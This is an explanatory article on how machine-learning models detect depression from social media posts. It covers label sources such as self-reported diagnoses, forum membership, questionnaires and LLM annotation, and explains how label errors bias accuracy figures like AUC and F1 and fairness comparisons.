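# Bias and error in detecting depression from social media text

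## How posts are turned into a depression prediction

A depression classifier is a computer model that takes a person's posts and returns a score, or a yes-or-no answer, for depression. Researchers began publishing such models in 2013, at first mostly for Twitter, hoping to find people who need help and are not getting it. The models make more mistakes for some groups than for others, and many of the mistakes result from choices developers make while building the models.

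In *Words Are the Voice of the Mind*, published in October 2026, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used large language models (LLMs) to fill in the Beck Depression Inventory-II (BDI-II) for Reddit users, based on their post histories. The BDI-II is a questionnaire of 21 items on which people rate their own symptoms from 0 to 3. The paper's worked example covers the item on loss of pleasure. The user had called a story hilarious, but had also written about being socially awkward and sitting alone all day, with the internet as the only escape from loneliness. An older method scored the item 1. The new system had first summarised the user's habits, including a tendency to joke when embarrassed or stressed, so it gave the cheerful posts less weight and scored the item 2, matching the user's own answer.

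The scores on the 21 items add up to a total between 0 and 63, which falls into one of four bands: minimal (up to 13), mild (14 to 19), moderate (20 to 28) or severe. On two collections of Reddit users, the best versions of the system put 40% and 52% of people in the right band. An older method that relied on hand-annotated posts got 50% and 51% right. Most of the LLMs tended to give item scores of 0 and 1, and Xu and colleagues warn that the system may underestimate severe cases. They intend it for preliminary screening, not diagnosis.

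### What the score is supposed to measure

Depression here means major depression, which comes in episodes. For an episode, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5-TR, requires five or more of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, and a change from how the person functioned before (reprinted in UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode*, 2024). At least one symptom must be low mood or loss of interest or pleasure. The other seven are changes in appetite or weight, disturbed sleep, visibly restless or slowed movement, tiredness, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, poor concentration, and recurrent thoughts of death.

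Someone who met these criteria two years ago may be well today, and their posts cover both periods. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes the test set for that year's eRisk, a yearly competition on detecting risks such as depression from online text. The depressed users' threads spanned about 1,695 days on average, or more than four and a half years, while a clinician asks about two weeks.

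The usual way to establish an episode is an interview. In a semi-structured interview, a clinician asks standard questions, adds others and judges the answers. In a fully structured interview, someone without clinical training can read a script word for word. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2018), in the abstracts of *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, describe the scripted version as potentially more reliable but possibly less valid.

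Interviews take time, so clinics and researchers often start with a questionnaire. The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire-9) has nine items, one for each DSM symptom of depression. People rate how often each symptom has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", for a total of 0 to 27. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product* classes symptoms as mild from 5, moderate from 10, moderately severe from 15 and severe from 20. The common cut-off for suspecting a current episode is 10. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* summarises a meta-analysis by Negeri and colleagues, which found that this cut-off correctly identifies 85% of the people whom a semi-structured interview finds depressed and correctly rules out 85% of the rest. A classifier trained on PHQ-9 scores therefore learns from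 labels that contain some errors.

### Building a classifier

Kamarudin, Beigi and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media for Mental Health*, divide the work into five steps: choosing a data set, cleaning the text, selecting features, fitting a model and evaluating it. Their list has no separate step for deciding who counts as depressed or whom to compare those people with, and these two decisions cause much of the bias and error.

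Both are easy to see in a Twitter data set that Coppersmith, Dredze and colleagues prepared for a competition at the Computational Linguistics and Clinical Psychology workshop and described in *CLPsych 2015 Shared Task* (2015). It covers users with depression and users with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), but only the depression part matters here.

**Collecting posts.** The organisers took up to 3,000 of each user's most recent public tweets. They dropped anyone with fewer than 25 tweets, or whose tweets were less than 75% English. Such filters are common. In *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media*, Chancellor and De Choudhury (2020) reviewed 75 studies from 2013 to 2018 and found that 28 set a minimum level of activity or engagement, which excludes people who post little.

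To find users with depression, the organisers searched for tweets that fit a pattern such as "I was just diagnosed with X". A person then read each match and removed jokes, quotations and other insincere statements. The organisers also deleted the diagnosis tweet itself so that a model could not succeed just by finding it, though some users mention their condition in other tweets. A self-reported diagnosis of this sort is a proxy label, meaning an online behaviour that researchers treat as if it were a clinical diagnosis. Chancellor and De Choudhury counted 17 studies that relied on self-disclosure and 25 that relied on membership of a community or network, such as posting in a mental health forum. Another 14 used a screening questionnaire and one used diagnostic codes from medical records, but all of these methods mislabel some people.

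**Choosing a control group.** The control group is the people labelled "not depressed". The CLPsych organisers drew theirs from Twitter users who had tweeted during a two-week window in early 2013. Age and gender affect how likely a person is to be diagnosed with depression, so the organisers paired each user labelled depressed with a control of the same gender and the closest age. Twitter did not supply age or gender, so a separate program guessed both from the user's language, and it had to classify everyone as either male or female. The organisers did not try to remove controls who were themselves depressed, and expected there were some.

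The training set held 327 depression users and the test set another 150, each with one matched control.

**Turning text into features.** A statistical model needs numbers, and researchers can get them in several ways from a post such as "I can't sleep and I hate myself" (an invented example).

- Word counts record how often each word, or each short run of words or characters (an n-gram), occurs.
- LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) is a dictionary that sorts words into categories such as first-person pronouns, anger and negative emotion. It would find three first-person words here and one negative one.
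- A topic model learns groups of words that tend to turn up together. It might assign part of this post to a group that also contains "tired" and "insomnia".
- An embedding is a long list of numbers from a neural network, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "Awake at 4 again, feeling worthless" would land nearby, although the two posts have no word in common.

Such features can pick up language habits that studies have linked to depression. *Automatic Depression Assessment using Machine Learning* (Song, Huo and colleagues, 2025) lists these habits. The best known is heavier use of "I", "me" and "mine", and others are more negative words and less use of "she" and "he".

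**Training.** During training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its scores separate the two labelled groups. The CLPsych organisers' own entry is simple enough to write down. They estimated how probable each sequence of five characters is in the tweets of depression users and in those of controls. A tweet containing a set $C$ of such sequences then gets the score

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\big[\log p(c \mid \text{depression}) - \log p(c \mid \text{control})\big].$$

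A sequence twice as common among depression users adds log 2, about 0.69, to the sum, and one twice as common among controls subtracts the same amount. The organisers scored each user by sliding a window of ten tweets along the user's history, summarising the scores inside each window (in one version, by the share of tweets that leaned towards depression), and taking the median over all windows.

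In this formula, any sequence of characters that is more common in one group moves the score, whether it comes from low mood or from the name of a band that the depression users happen to like. A confound is a trait that differs between the groups and that a model can use in place of signs of depression. Matching the groups on age and gender is an attempt to remove two confounds.

**Setting a cut-off.** To turn a model's scores into yes-or-no predictions, someone chooses a cut-off above which the model flags a person as depressed. Every cut-off misses some depressed people and flags some who are not, because the two groups' scores overlap. The same is true of the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, which pools 100 studies and 44,503 people, gives an average score of 13 for people with major depression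 and 4 for everyone else, with standard deviations of 6 and 4. Raising the cut-off misses more depressed people but wrongly flags fewer others. *The validity and reliability of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening depression* reports that among primary-care patients in Botswana, raising it from 10 to 11 lowered the share of depressed people flagged from 68.6% to 60.0% and raised the share of others correctly cleared from 79.6% to 81.6%.

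**Testing.** Developers then run the model on posts from people who were not in its training data. The CLPsych competition used 300 test users from the same collection as the training users. All the serious entries beat chance, and supervised topic models from the University of Maryland did best. Combining all 47 submitted systems did no better than Maryland's alone. The organisers concluded that none of the competition's tasks had been solved. External validation is a harder test because it uses people gathered in a different way.

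### Reading the accuracy figures

Suppose a classifier examines 100 people, of whom 20 are depressed, with these (invented) results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not depressed | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of depressed people whom the model flags: 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without depression whom it leaves unflagged, here 68 of 80, or 85%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are in fact depressed, 16 of 28, or 57%. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value:

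$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.80 \times 0.57}{0.80 + 0.57} \approx 0.67.$$

Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, is 84%, but a model that never flagged anybody would score 80%.

AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model scores a random depressed person above a random person who is not depressed, and 0.5 is chance. Calculating it requires the underlying scores, not just the table. There are 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs here. If the depressed person has the higher score in 1,400 of them, the AUC is 0.875. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing models but gives little information about what would happen if someone used one.

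Some of these figures depend heavily on the proportion of depressed people in the test set. In a test of 100 depressed people and 100 others, the same classifier, with the same sensitivity and specificity, flags 80 of the depressed people and 15 of the others. Its positive predictive value rises to 84% and its F1 to 0.82. The CLPsych test set has the same even split, and its organisers cautioned that each false alarm in it could represent 7 to 15 in a more realistic population.

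Computer scientists usually call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision". The CLPsych organisers mislabelled the sensitivity axis of their charts as "precision".

### From Twitter surveys to language models

In an early study, *Predicting Depression via Social Media*, De Choudhury, Gamon and colleagues (2013) paid online workers to complete the CES-D, a 20-item depression questionnaire, and share their Twitter names. The final sample had 171 people who scored above the cut-off and 305 who did not. The researchers computed 188 features from up to a year of each person's tweets, including word categories, posting times and network size. For the depressed group, these tweets came before the reported onset of depression. The depressed group used first-person pronouns 68% more. The best model had a sensitivity of 0.63, a positive predictive value of 0.74 and an accuracy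 of about 72%, compared with 64% for labelling everyone "not depressed".

Surveys are slow and expensive. In *Quantifying Mental Health Signals in Twitter*, Coppersmith, Dredze and Harman (2014) introduced a cheaper method, later used for the CLPsych data set, of searching for posts that say "I was diagnosed with X". They found 441 users who reported a depression diagnosis and compared them with 5,728 random controls. Their model identified 48% of the depression group when allowed to wrongly flag 10% of controls, and 68% when allowed to wrongly flag 20%.

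Later developers replaced hand-made features with neural networks pre-trained on large amounts of text and fine-tuned on labelled posts. Prompting an LLM can remove the need for fine-tuning. In *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models*, Gulino and Petrucci (2026) asked models to mark eight emotions, such as hopelessness and loneliness, as true or false for a single Reddit comment. Their best model, Gemma 3 27B, had an F1 of 0.75 without any task-specific training, against 0.80 for the best fine-tuned model. They then added up the emotions, with triple weight for suicidal intent and double for hopelessness and worthlessness, and called a total of 7 or more severe depression. (They give the maximum as 13, but the weights sum to 12.) Human annotations support the emotion labels, but the researchers chose the weights and severity bands themselves, and one comment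 can hardly show whether symptoms lasted two weeks.

So developers who skip training still have to choose the prompt, the weights and the cut-offs, and they still need labelled users to check the answers. Xu and colleagues did no training for the task either, but they gave their LLMs example posts for each score. For every questionnaire item, their system rewrote the clinical wording as things people might post, retrieved the 25 posts with the closest embeddings and used them to pick a score. The system also used a summary of the user's habits, and leaving it out cut the share of people placed in the right severity band from 40% to 29%.

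Trained classifiers are still used alongside prompting. For eRisk 2025, Parapar and colleagues released the Reddit threads of 102 depressed users and 807 controls one at a time, and after each thread a system could either raise a final alert or wait for more. They scored systems on whether their alerts were correct and how much they read before raising them. *DS@GT at eRisk 2025* (2025) describes one team's tests of temporal attention models, neural networks that learn how much weight to give each item in a time-ordered sequence. One eRisk 2026 task used live conversations instead of post histories. Systems questioned LLMs fine-tuned to imitate people with different levels of depression, then estimated a BDI-II total for each. *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (2026) reports that using separate LLM agents for interviewing and scoring made the results more reliable but roughly doubled the cost.

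## Where the labels come from and how they go wrong

A depression classifier learns to reproduce the labels in its training data, including the wrong ones. Label noise is the mismatch between people's labels and their true condition, which arises because some people who are well are labelled depressed and some who are depressed are labelled "not depressed".

Few data sets include a clinician's diagnosis. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) gives two reasons: judging a person's mental health takes expert knowledge, and the results are so sensitive that institutions can share little of them. Most researchers instead use proxy labels because they are much easier to collect in bulk.

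The table below lists the main sources of labels. The counts come from the 75 studies that Chancellor and De Choudhury reviewed, about half of them on depression. They add up to more than 75 because many studies used more than one method.

| Source of the label | Studies | What it records | Wrongly included | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human assessment, mainly of posts | 27 | A reader's judgement of the text | People describing someone else's symptoms or a passing mood | People who do not write about their symptoms |
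| Community or network | 25 | Where a person posts, or whom they follow | People asking on behalf of others, people who have recovered | People who never join |
| Self-disclosure | 17 | A public statement about a condition | People who diagnosed themselves, people who have recovered | Undiagnosed people, people who keep quiet |
| Questionnaire | 14 | A person's answers about recent symptoms | People with anxiety or general distress | People who under-report or decline to take part |
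| Language model | None (the review ends in 2018) | A model's reading of the text | As for human readers | As for human readers |

Ten studies searched for keywords, such as the names of symptoms, and nine reused labels from earlier data sets, often assuming that those labels were right. Of the 75 studies, 33 accepted their first signal without checking it. Another 40 combined two methods, often having a person check the matches as the second step. Chancellor and De Choudhury found that none of the papers discussed which method was appropriate.

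### Forum membership and followed accounts

Researchers using the loosest labels treat taking part in a community as a diagnosis. They have based these labels on posts in mental health communities on Reddit and LiveJournal, accounts followed on Twitter and hashtags on Instagram.

Some people post in depression forums about someone else's symptoms. Milintsevich, Sirts and Dias (2024), in *Your Model Is Not Predicting Depression Well And That Is Why*, examined 170 posts from Reddit's r/depression_help and found that 18 described another person's symptoms. In one, the writer had tried to talk to a man about ways of dealing with stress, but he was not interested. A label based on forum membership would count all 18 writers as depressed. Some of them may be, but their posts are evidence about someone else.

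The Chinese data set *MATCHA* (2026), which covers seven disorders, starts from Super-Topics, the topic communities on the social network Weibo. Joining a Super-Topic does not necessarily imply a clinical diagnosis, so the developers then used an LLM to pick out posts with explicit evidence of a mental health problem. Membership is also an unreliable label for people who have recovered. Some of the eating disorder studies in Chancellor and De Choudhury's review removed members of recovery communities for this reason. The same problem arises with depression when someone who has recovered stays on a forum to help others.

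Using membership in a depression forum as the label also misses every depressed person who never joins. Members write about depression because that is what the forum is for, so a classifier can easily learn to recognize the topic instead of the illness.

*Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (Shani and Stade, 2025) classes forum membership and self-declared diagnosis as unvalidated measures, and cites earlier work in which both performed poorly outside the data sets they came from.

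### Self-reported diagnosis

A self-reported diagnosis is more specific than forum membership, since the person has at least made a claim about themselves. This way of labeling users spread quickly after its first use on Twitter. *SMHD* (2018), for instance, applies it to Reddit users across nine conditions.

The method records only that someone wrote a certain sentence. Some people diagnose themselves before seeing a professional or instead of seeing one. According to *Self-Diagnosis of Mental Disorders*, a qualitative study, this typically begins online, when people look up their symptoms or come across someone with similar difficulties on TikTok or a forum and conclude that they have the same disorder. They are sometimes right. A search pattern that requires the word "diagnosed" will exclude many of them, but it cannot establish who made the diagnosis.

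People's reports that a professional diagnosed them with depression are also unreliable. Shani and Stade cite studies in which such reports agreed only modestly with semi-structured interviews.

Labels based on self-reported diagnoses miss people who keep their diagnosis private and people who have never seen a clinician. The examples of depression therefore come mostly from people who have already seen a doctor, rather than from the untreated people developers hoped to find.

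Even finding the disclosures is error-prone. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *WPG-MoE*, audited SWDD, a large Chinese data set of Weibo users. SWDD labels 3,711 users as depressed, and flags 1,434 of them as having disclosed the condition and 2,277 as not having done so. The auditors screened for mismatches, reviewed each candidate by hand and found that 399 of the 2,277 (17.5%) had disclosed it, including one who had written about being diagnosed with depression two days earlier. They changed only 16 of the 1,434 flags from "yes" to "no", but the true number of errors in that direction is probably higher, because they made this change only when the user's remaining posts contained no words about depression, anxiety, medication or treatment.

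All 3,711 users count as depressed regardless of the flag, so the audit did not change who was labelled depressed. It also did not look for depressed people among the controls. The flag's errors affect comparisons between people who disclose their depression and people who do not, because more than one in six of the users originally flagged as not disclosing had done so.

### How people who disclose differ

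Depression is easier to detect in people who disclose it. Li and colleagues had readers sort 360 users labelled depressed, drawn from three datasets (SWDD, a Twitter collection and eRisk 2025), by the kind of evidence in their posts. Of these users, 170 had posted a first-person statement of diagnosis or treatment. Another 96 had symptoms that recurred over time but no such statement, 23 had only a few intense posts, and 45 had a mixture of evidence. The remaining 26, about 7%, had too little evidence to judge. Six classifiers tested on these groups did best on people who disclosed or whose symptoms recurred, and worst on people with a few intense posts.

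People who disclose their depression also differ in ways that have little to do with how ill they are. In *Then and Now*, Harrigian and Dredze (2022) found that many Twitter users in the depression group of the CLPsych 2015 competition tweeted about sex, family conflict or drug use, subjects most people avoid in public. They also quarrelled with other users and often mentioned other conditions, such as bipolar disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety.

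People who are comfortable announcing a depression diagnosis are probably comfortable with other taboo subjects too. Clinical studies have found that people with depression generally disclose their emotions less than others do, although some studies have found that depressed and anxious people overshare on social media. A classifier trained on people who announce their diagnosis can therefore learn to recognise openness. It can also learn to recognise neuroticism, a lasting tendency towards negative emotion that is common in people with depression but is not itself an illness.

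Harrigian and Dredze distinguish detecting people who live with depression from detecting those who also say so, two tasks that researchers tend to treat as one. Self-reported diagnoses provide examples only for the second task. People from communities that frown on talking about mental illness are especially likely to be missing from these examples.

A high test score does not rule out gaps in the labelled data. *Contextual Gaps in Machine Learning for Mental Illness Prediction* (2023) built a classifier from diagnostic disclosures and reported an F1 of 0.91. Its qualitative examination of the data and the model then found that the disclosures covered a narrow range of experiences of diagnosis, which led to paradoxical model behaviour that the F1 did not reflect. When the test set gets its labels from the same kind of disclosure as the training set, people with other experiences are missing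 from both.

### Labels that go out of date

Depression comes in episodes, but a data set usually attaches one label to a person's whole posting history. To measure the effect of this practice, Harrigian and Dredze got permission to trace the accounts in the CLPsych data set and collected newer tweets, up to 2021. They matched 444 of the 477 people in the depression group but only 172 of the 872 controls.

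A doctoral student in computer science then read tweets from 300 of these people, up to 30 per person for each three-year period, and judged whether the tweets showed evidence of depression. The student relied mainly on the nine DSM criteria and counted any explicit mention of a diagnosis, or of living with depression, as strong evidence. The numbers below are counts of people, and the rows for "at least some" include those with strong evidence.

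| | 2012–2015 | 2015–2018 | 2018–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression group, at least some evidence | 164 of 215 | 49 of 107 | 31 of 79 |
| Depression group, strong evidence | 136 of 215 | 28 of 107 | 16 of 79 |
| Controls, at least some evidence | 15 of 83 | 10 of 50 | 5 of 40 |
| Controls, strong evidence | 3 of 83 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 40 |

In the depression group, the share with at least some evidence of depression fell from 76% to 45% and then to 39%. The share with strong evidence fell further, from 63% to 20%. In the last period, the depression group still showed signs of depression about three times as often as the controls.

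The direction of the change fits what clinicians know about depression, but its size is uncertain. The organisers had chosen these people for announcing a diagnosis around the time of the first period, which gave that period an advantage. The student never saw a full history, only the 30 tweets that most raised a classifier's estimate of depression. That classifier makes mistakes, so tweets the student didn't see could contain clearer signs.

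Readers also disagreed. Two other people judged a subsample, and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.44 with four answer options and 0.50 with three. It was 0.36 for whether a person's depression was in remission. The readers differed in how readily they chose "uncertain" and in how much they treated displays of emotion as a sign of depression.

In a second experiment, Harrigian and Dredze trained a simple word-based classifier for each period on 250 tweets per person and tested it on other people from the same period. The AUC was 0.71 for 2012–2015, 0.66 for 2015–2018 and 0.68 for 2018–2021. A classifier trained on the oldest tweets scored 0.69 on the newest. If six in ten of the labels no longer applied, the AUC should have fallen much more.

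Perhaps the student missed signs that human readers easily overlook but a classifier can detect, such as heavier use of "I" and "me". A more worrying possibility is that the classifier was recognising lasting traits or interests that distinguished the depression group from the start, and so kept picking out the same people after they had recovered. The data did contain some differences of this kind, including a surplus of pop-star fan accounts in the depression group. We cannot tell from the experiment how much each explanation contributes.

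Harrigian and Dredze nevertheless defend self-reported diagnoses as a source of labels. In the original period, most people in the depression group showed clear signs that matched the clinical criteria, and many of those signs were stable for years. Other data sets built the same way have produced findings that agree with clinical knowledge. The alternative, clinical measurement, is expensive, and privacy rules often prevent researchers from sharing the results. Harrigian and Dredze caution that their evidence comes from one data set on one platform.

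One recommendation is to record the date of each diagnosis and any other psychiatric diagnoses. Algorithms that need little computation can find many of the dates in the text. The date matters even for recent disclosures, because ten people in the depression group already seemed to be in remission in 2012–2015.

### Depressed people among the controls

Researchers often check the "not depressed" label less carefully than the "depressed" one. In the review by Chancellor and De Choudhury, 29 studies tried to confirm that their controls did not have the condition, for instance by requiring a low questionnaire score. But 23 drew controls at random from the platform, and 22 accepted users as controls if they had not disclosed the condition. Both methods let people who are depressed but have not said so into the control group.

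In the reading exercise, 3 of 83 CLPsych controls, or about 4%, showed strong evidence of depression in 2012–2015. This was a first estimate of how many of the controls had depression. Harrigian and Dredze knew of no earlier tangible evidence that random controls included people with depression.

The sample had only 83 people, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%. The figure also counts only people whose depression was obvious from 30 tweets, so it leaves out depressed people who did not tweet about it. Another 12 controls showed weaker evidence of depression. Including them brings the total to 18%, but that probably counts some people who were merely in a bad mood, given how differently the readers treated emotional tweets.

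When a classifier correctly flags a depressed control, the test counts it as a false alarm.

### Questionnaires

Questionnaires avoid several of these problems. Everyone answers the same questions, so the controls get the same check as the depression group. The answers are dated and do not depend on whether a person writes about illness online.

Labels from self-report questionnaires can also be wrong. Shani and Stade note that some people lack insight into their symptoms, and that others tend to agree or disagree with whatever a question asks. Some depression questionnaires may measure general distress or anxiety as much as depression. The PHQ-9 was designed for primary care, and in specialist mental health clinics it has low specificity and a low positive predictive value.

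Researchers usually turn the score into a yes-or-no label, which adds another source of error. With a cut-off of 10 on the PHQ-9, a person who scores 9 and a person who scores 10 get opposite labels although their symptoms barely differ. Long-term studies have found that people often move above and below diagnostic thresholds from week to week, so the label can depend on the day someone fills in the form. Shani and Stade recommend predicting the score itself and recruiting people with as wide a range of severity as possible.

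The date of a questionnaire helps only if the posts come from around the same time, but researchers often pair a questionnaire with months or years of posts.

Questionnaire studies also include only people who agree to fill in a form and share their accounts. Seven of the reviewed studies then removed participants from their online surveys for reasons such as answering too quickly, failing attention checks or not finishing. These rules catch careless answers, but poor concentration is a symptom of depression, so they could also remove some people with depression.

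### Crowd workers and clinicians

Human assessment was the most common source of labels in the review. Clinicians, the researchers themselves or paid workers on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk read the posts and labelled them. Many of them judged single posts, which do not contain enough information to diagnose a depressive episode. Of the 75 studies, 25 predicted the status of posts and then treated the result as the status of the person who wrote them.

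Readers without clinical training also make mistakes about what a post contains. PRIMATE is a set of 2,003 posts from r/depression_help in which five crowd workers marked each of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms as present or absent. The annotators' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (like alpha, 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance), rose from 0.67 to 0.85 after mental health professionals became involved. The PRIMATE paper does not explain what the professionals did.

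Milintsevich and colleagues noticed that classifiers trained on PRIMATE did poorly on one symptom, loss of interest or pleasure, and that larger models did worse than a small one. They suspected the labels were at fault, so one of the team, a practising clinical psychology intern, reread 170 posts and gave each up to two marks for this symptom. "Mentioned" meant that the post touched on the symptom without showing how long it had lasted or how strong it was, and "answerable" meant that the post gave clear evidence of it. One post, whose writer had no drive to do anything and probably would not appreciate it if life went well, got only "mentioned". Another, whose writer used to escape into YouTube and Reddit for hours and no longer enjoyed even that, got "answerable" because it described a lost interest.

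The crowd workers' labels barely agreed with the intern's, with a kappa of 0.09 for "mentioned" and 0.03 for "answerable". Of the posts marked in PRIMATE as showing loss of interest, the intern found some mention of it in 27% and clear evidence in 9%. The crowd workers also missed 42% of the posts in which the intern found clear evidence. Many of the wrongly marked posts seemed to describe inner tension, which a different depression scale lists as a separate symptom.

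Only one professional made this judgement, and loss of interest is among the hardest symptoms to pin down. The team also picked posts on which a classifier had got at least one symptom wrong, which could exaggerate the problem, though these made up 170 of the 200 posts in the validation set. The crowd workers' high agreement had not revealed the problem, because people who share a misunderstanding of a symptom will agree with one another about it.

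Other projects have involved professionals more closely. For D2S, a set of tweets labelled with PHQ-9 symptoms, a majority vote settled conflicts between crowd workers' labels and a psychiatrist broke ties. A psychiatrist then checked 100 random examples. Two professionals who later annotated a sample of D2S reported no conflicts with its labels. In *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (2025), clinical psychologists and other licensed professionals did the labelling themselves. They highlighted the words that expressed depression and chose from 12 symptom categories derived from the DSM, so another professional can see the basis for each label.

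Expert readers cannot correct for how the posts were selected. The gold standard data set contains only posts that suggested distress or self-disclosure and were long and clear enough to annotate reliably. The psychologists would never see the posts of a depressed person who writes just short remarks about football.

### Labels written by language models

LLMs can label far more posts than people can read. Li and colleagues had one, Qwen3-max, score 909,794 posts for symptoms, signs of crisis and mentions of treatment, and used the scores to help train their classifier. Developers usually check such labels by having people annotate a small sample. Four checks from 2026 gave quite different results.

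*BanglishDepYT* (2026) is a data set of Bengali comments from YouTube videos about mental health. Its developers compared labels from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, with human labels on 1,000 comments. The two matched on 81% of comments, with a kappa of 0.61; the developers call anything above 0.60 substantial agreement. The model then labelled 101,000 comments. The developers discarded 4,929 ambiguous ones and kept 96,071, of which 26,829 were labelled "depressive". At the error rate found in the check, about 18,000 of the labels they kept would be wrong. Dropping the ambiguous comments should have reduced that number by an unknown amount.

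*MATCHA* checked its LLM's labels by having readers judge 100 posts that the LLM had accepted as containing evidence of a mental health problem and 100 that it had rejected, without telling them which were which. Where the readers were unanimous, the LLM had been right about 95.8% of the posts it accepted. That figure leaves out the 19% of posts on which the readers disagreed, which are presumably the hard ones, where an LLM is most likely to go wrong.

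Li and colleagues ran a larger check on 5,820 posts, with computer science graduate students as the readers. Qwen3-max found 89% of the posts that the students had marked as containing any depressive symptom, and 77% of its picks matched the students' labels, so it marked about 16% more posts than they did.

A fourth check found the opposite tendency. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) looked for depressive symptoms in tweets by people who report having ADHD or autism. In a sample of 150 tweets, a human annotator marked a symptom in 74 and the LLM in 38, and the kappa between them was 0.28. Much of the gap came from depressed mood, which the human marked in 33 tweets and the LLM in 12.

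The study's first author then settled the 71 disagreements, siding with the LLM in 47 cases and with the human in 17, and choosing a new label in 7. The final count was 50 tweets with symptoms. By that standard, the human had counted 24 too many and the LLM 12 too few. One person's decisions are a weak standard, but they show that when an LLM and a human disagree, the LLM is not always wrong.

LLM labels may therefore err in either direction. Xu and colleagues' LLMs also tended to underestimate BDI-II scores, while Qwen3-max tended to overestimate them. The models, prompts and samples all differed, and any of these could explain the contrast.

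All four checks compare an LLM with people reading the same text. If the readers misunderstand a symptom, as PRIMATE's crowd workers seem to have done, an LLM that agrees with them is wrong in the same way. Like the readers, the LLM also has only what the person wrote to go on. Shani and Stade suggest a stronger test for proxy labels, which is to collect an established clinical measure for at least part of the sample and check how closely the labels follow it. This test would suit LLM labels equally well. Where it is impossible, they advise combining several proxies and stating plainly that a variable built from tweets is different from a clinical diagnosis.

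## What label errors do to a model and its test score

Wrong labels affect both what a depression classifier learns in training and how developers score it in testing. The size and direction of these effects depend on whether the errors are random or systematic.

Errors are random if, among people with the same true condition, the chance of a wrong label does not depend on what they write. A clerk who mistyped one label in twenty would cause random errors. Errors are systematic if they correlate with something in the text, as when depressed people who never write about their feelings are put in the control group more often than those who do. Theorists call this instance-dependent noise, the subject of *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016). Random errors in the test labels make a classifier look worse than it is, but systematic errors can make it look far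 better.

### Random errors

Let $a$ be the share of people labelled depressed who are not depressed, and $b$ the share of controls who are. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved that if the errors do not depend on the text, then

$$\text{measured AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - a - b)\left(\text{true AUC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

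where the true AUC is what the same scores would earn against correct labels.

The formula follows from the definition of AUC, which compares a random person labelled depressed with a random control. Take $a = 0.24$, $b = 0.04$ and a true AUC of 0.80. In 73% of pairs the labels are right, and the classifier ranks 80% of these pairs correctly. In 26% of pairs both people are depressed or both are well, so the classifier agrees with the labels only half the time. In the remaining 1% the labels are the wrong way round, and the classifier agrees with them only when it is mistaken, 20% of the time. The measured AUC is

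$$0.73 \times 0.80 + 0.26 \times 0.50 + 0.01 \times 0.20 \approx 0.716.$$

With these error rates, even a perfect classifier would measure only 0.86.

The two error rates come from the CLPsych Twitter data, where Harrigian and Dredze found at least some evidence of depression in 76% of the depression group and strong evidence in 4% of controls. Using these two figures together makes the labels look more accurate, because it applies a lenient standard to the depression group and a strict one to controls. Applying either standard to both groups gives a measured AUC of about 0.68.

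Because $a$ and $b$ are properties of the test set, random errors shrink every classifier's lead over chance by the same factor, so the better of two classifiers still scores higher, but by less. Menon and colleagues show that the same is true of balanced error, the average of the share of depressed people missed and the share of others wrongly flagged. They also give strong evidence that it is true of essentially no other measure.

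Label errors can, for example, make F1 rank two classifiers in the wrong order. Suppose a test set has 100 people labelled depressed and 100 controls, with the error rates above. A cautious classifier has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, and a more liberal one has 0.85 and 0.75 (all invented figures). The cautious classifier has the higher F1 when judged by people's true conditions (0.79 against 0.76), but the lower F1 when judged by the labels (0.67 against 0.71). This is because it correctly classifies most of the 24 people mislabelled "depressed" as not depressed, and the test counts each of these correct results as a miss.

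Random errors do less damage in training. Menon and colleagues randomly flipped labels in several standard data sets, trained small neural networks on them and tested the networks on correct labels. On Spambase, a collection of emails sorted into spam and not spam, they flipped 20% of one class and 40% of the other, and the AUC fell only from 0.975 to 0.951. The losses were larger on small data sets with many errors. None of these data sets involved mental health, but the theory behind the result is general. More training data can make up for random errors in training, but a larger test set with the same error rates only gives a more precise estimate of the same wrong score.

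### Errors that differ between groups

A fairness test compares a classifier's accuracy across groups, such as men and women, but one group's labels may be worse than another's. Suppose doctors miss depression more often in one group. Fewer of its depressed members then have a diagnosis to report, so more of them end up among the controls. Let $a$ be 0.10 in both groups, and let $b$ be 0.02 in the well-diagnosed group and 0.15 in the underdiagnosed one. A classifier with a true AUC of 0.80 in both groups then measures

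$$0.5 + 0.88 \times 0.30 = 0.764 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.5 + 0.75 \times 0.30 = 0.725.$$

The classifier seems to work less well for the underdiagnosed group, although it works equally well for both.

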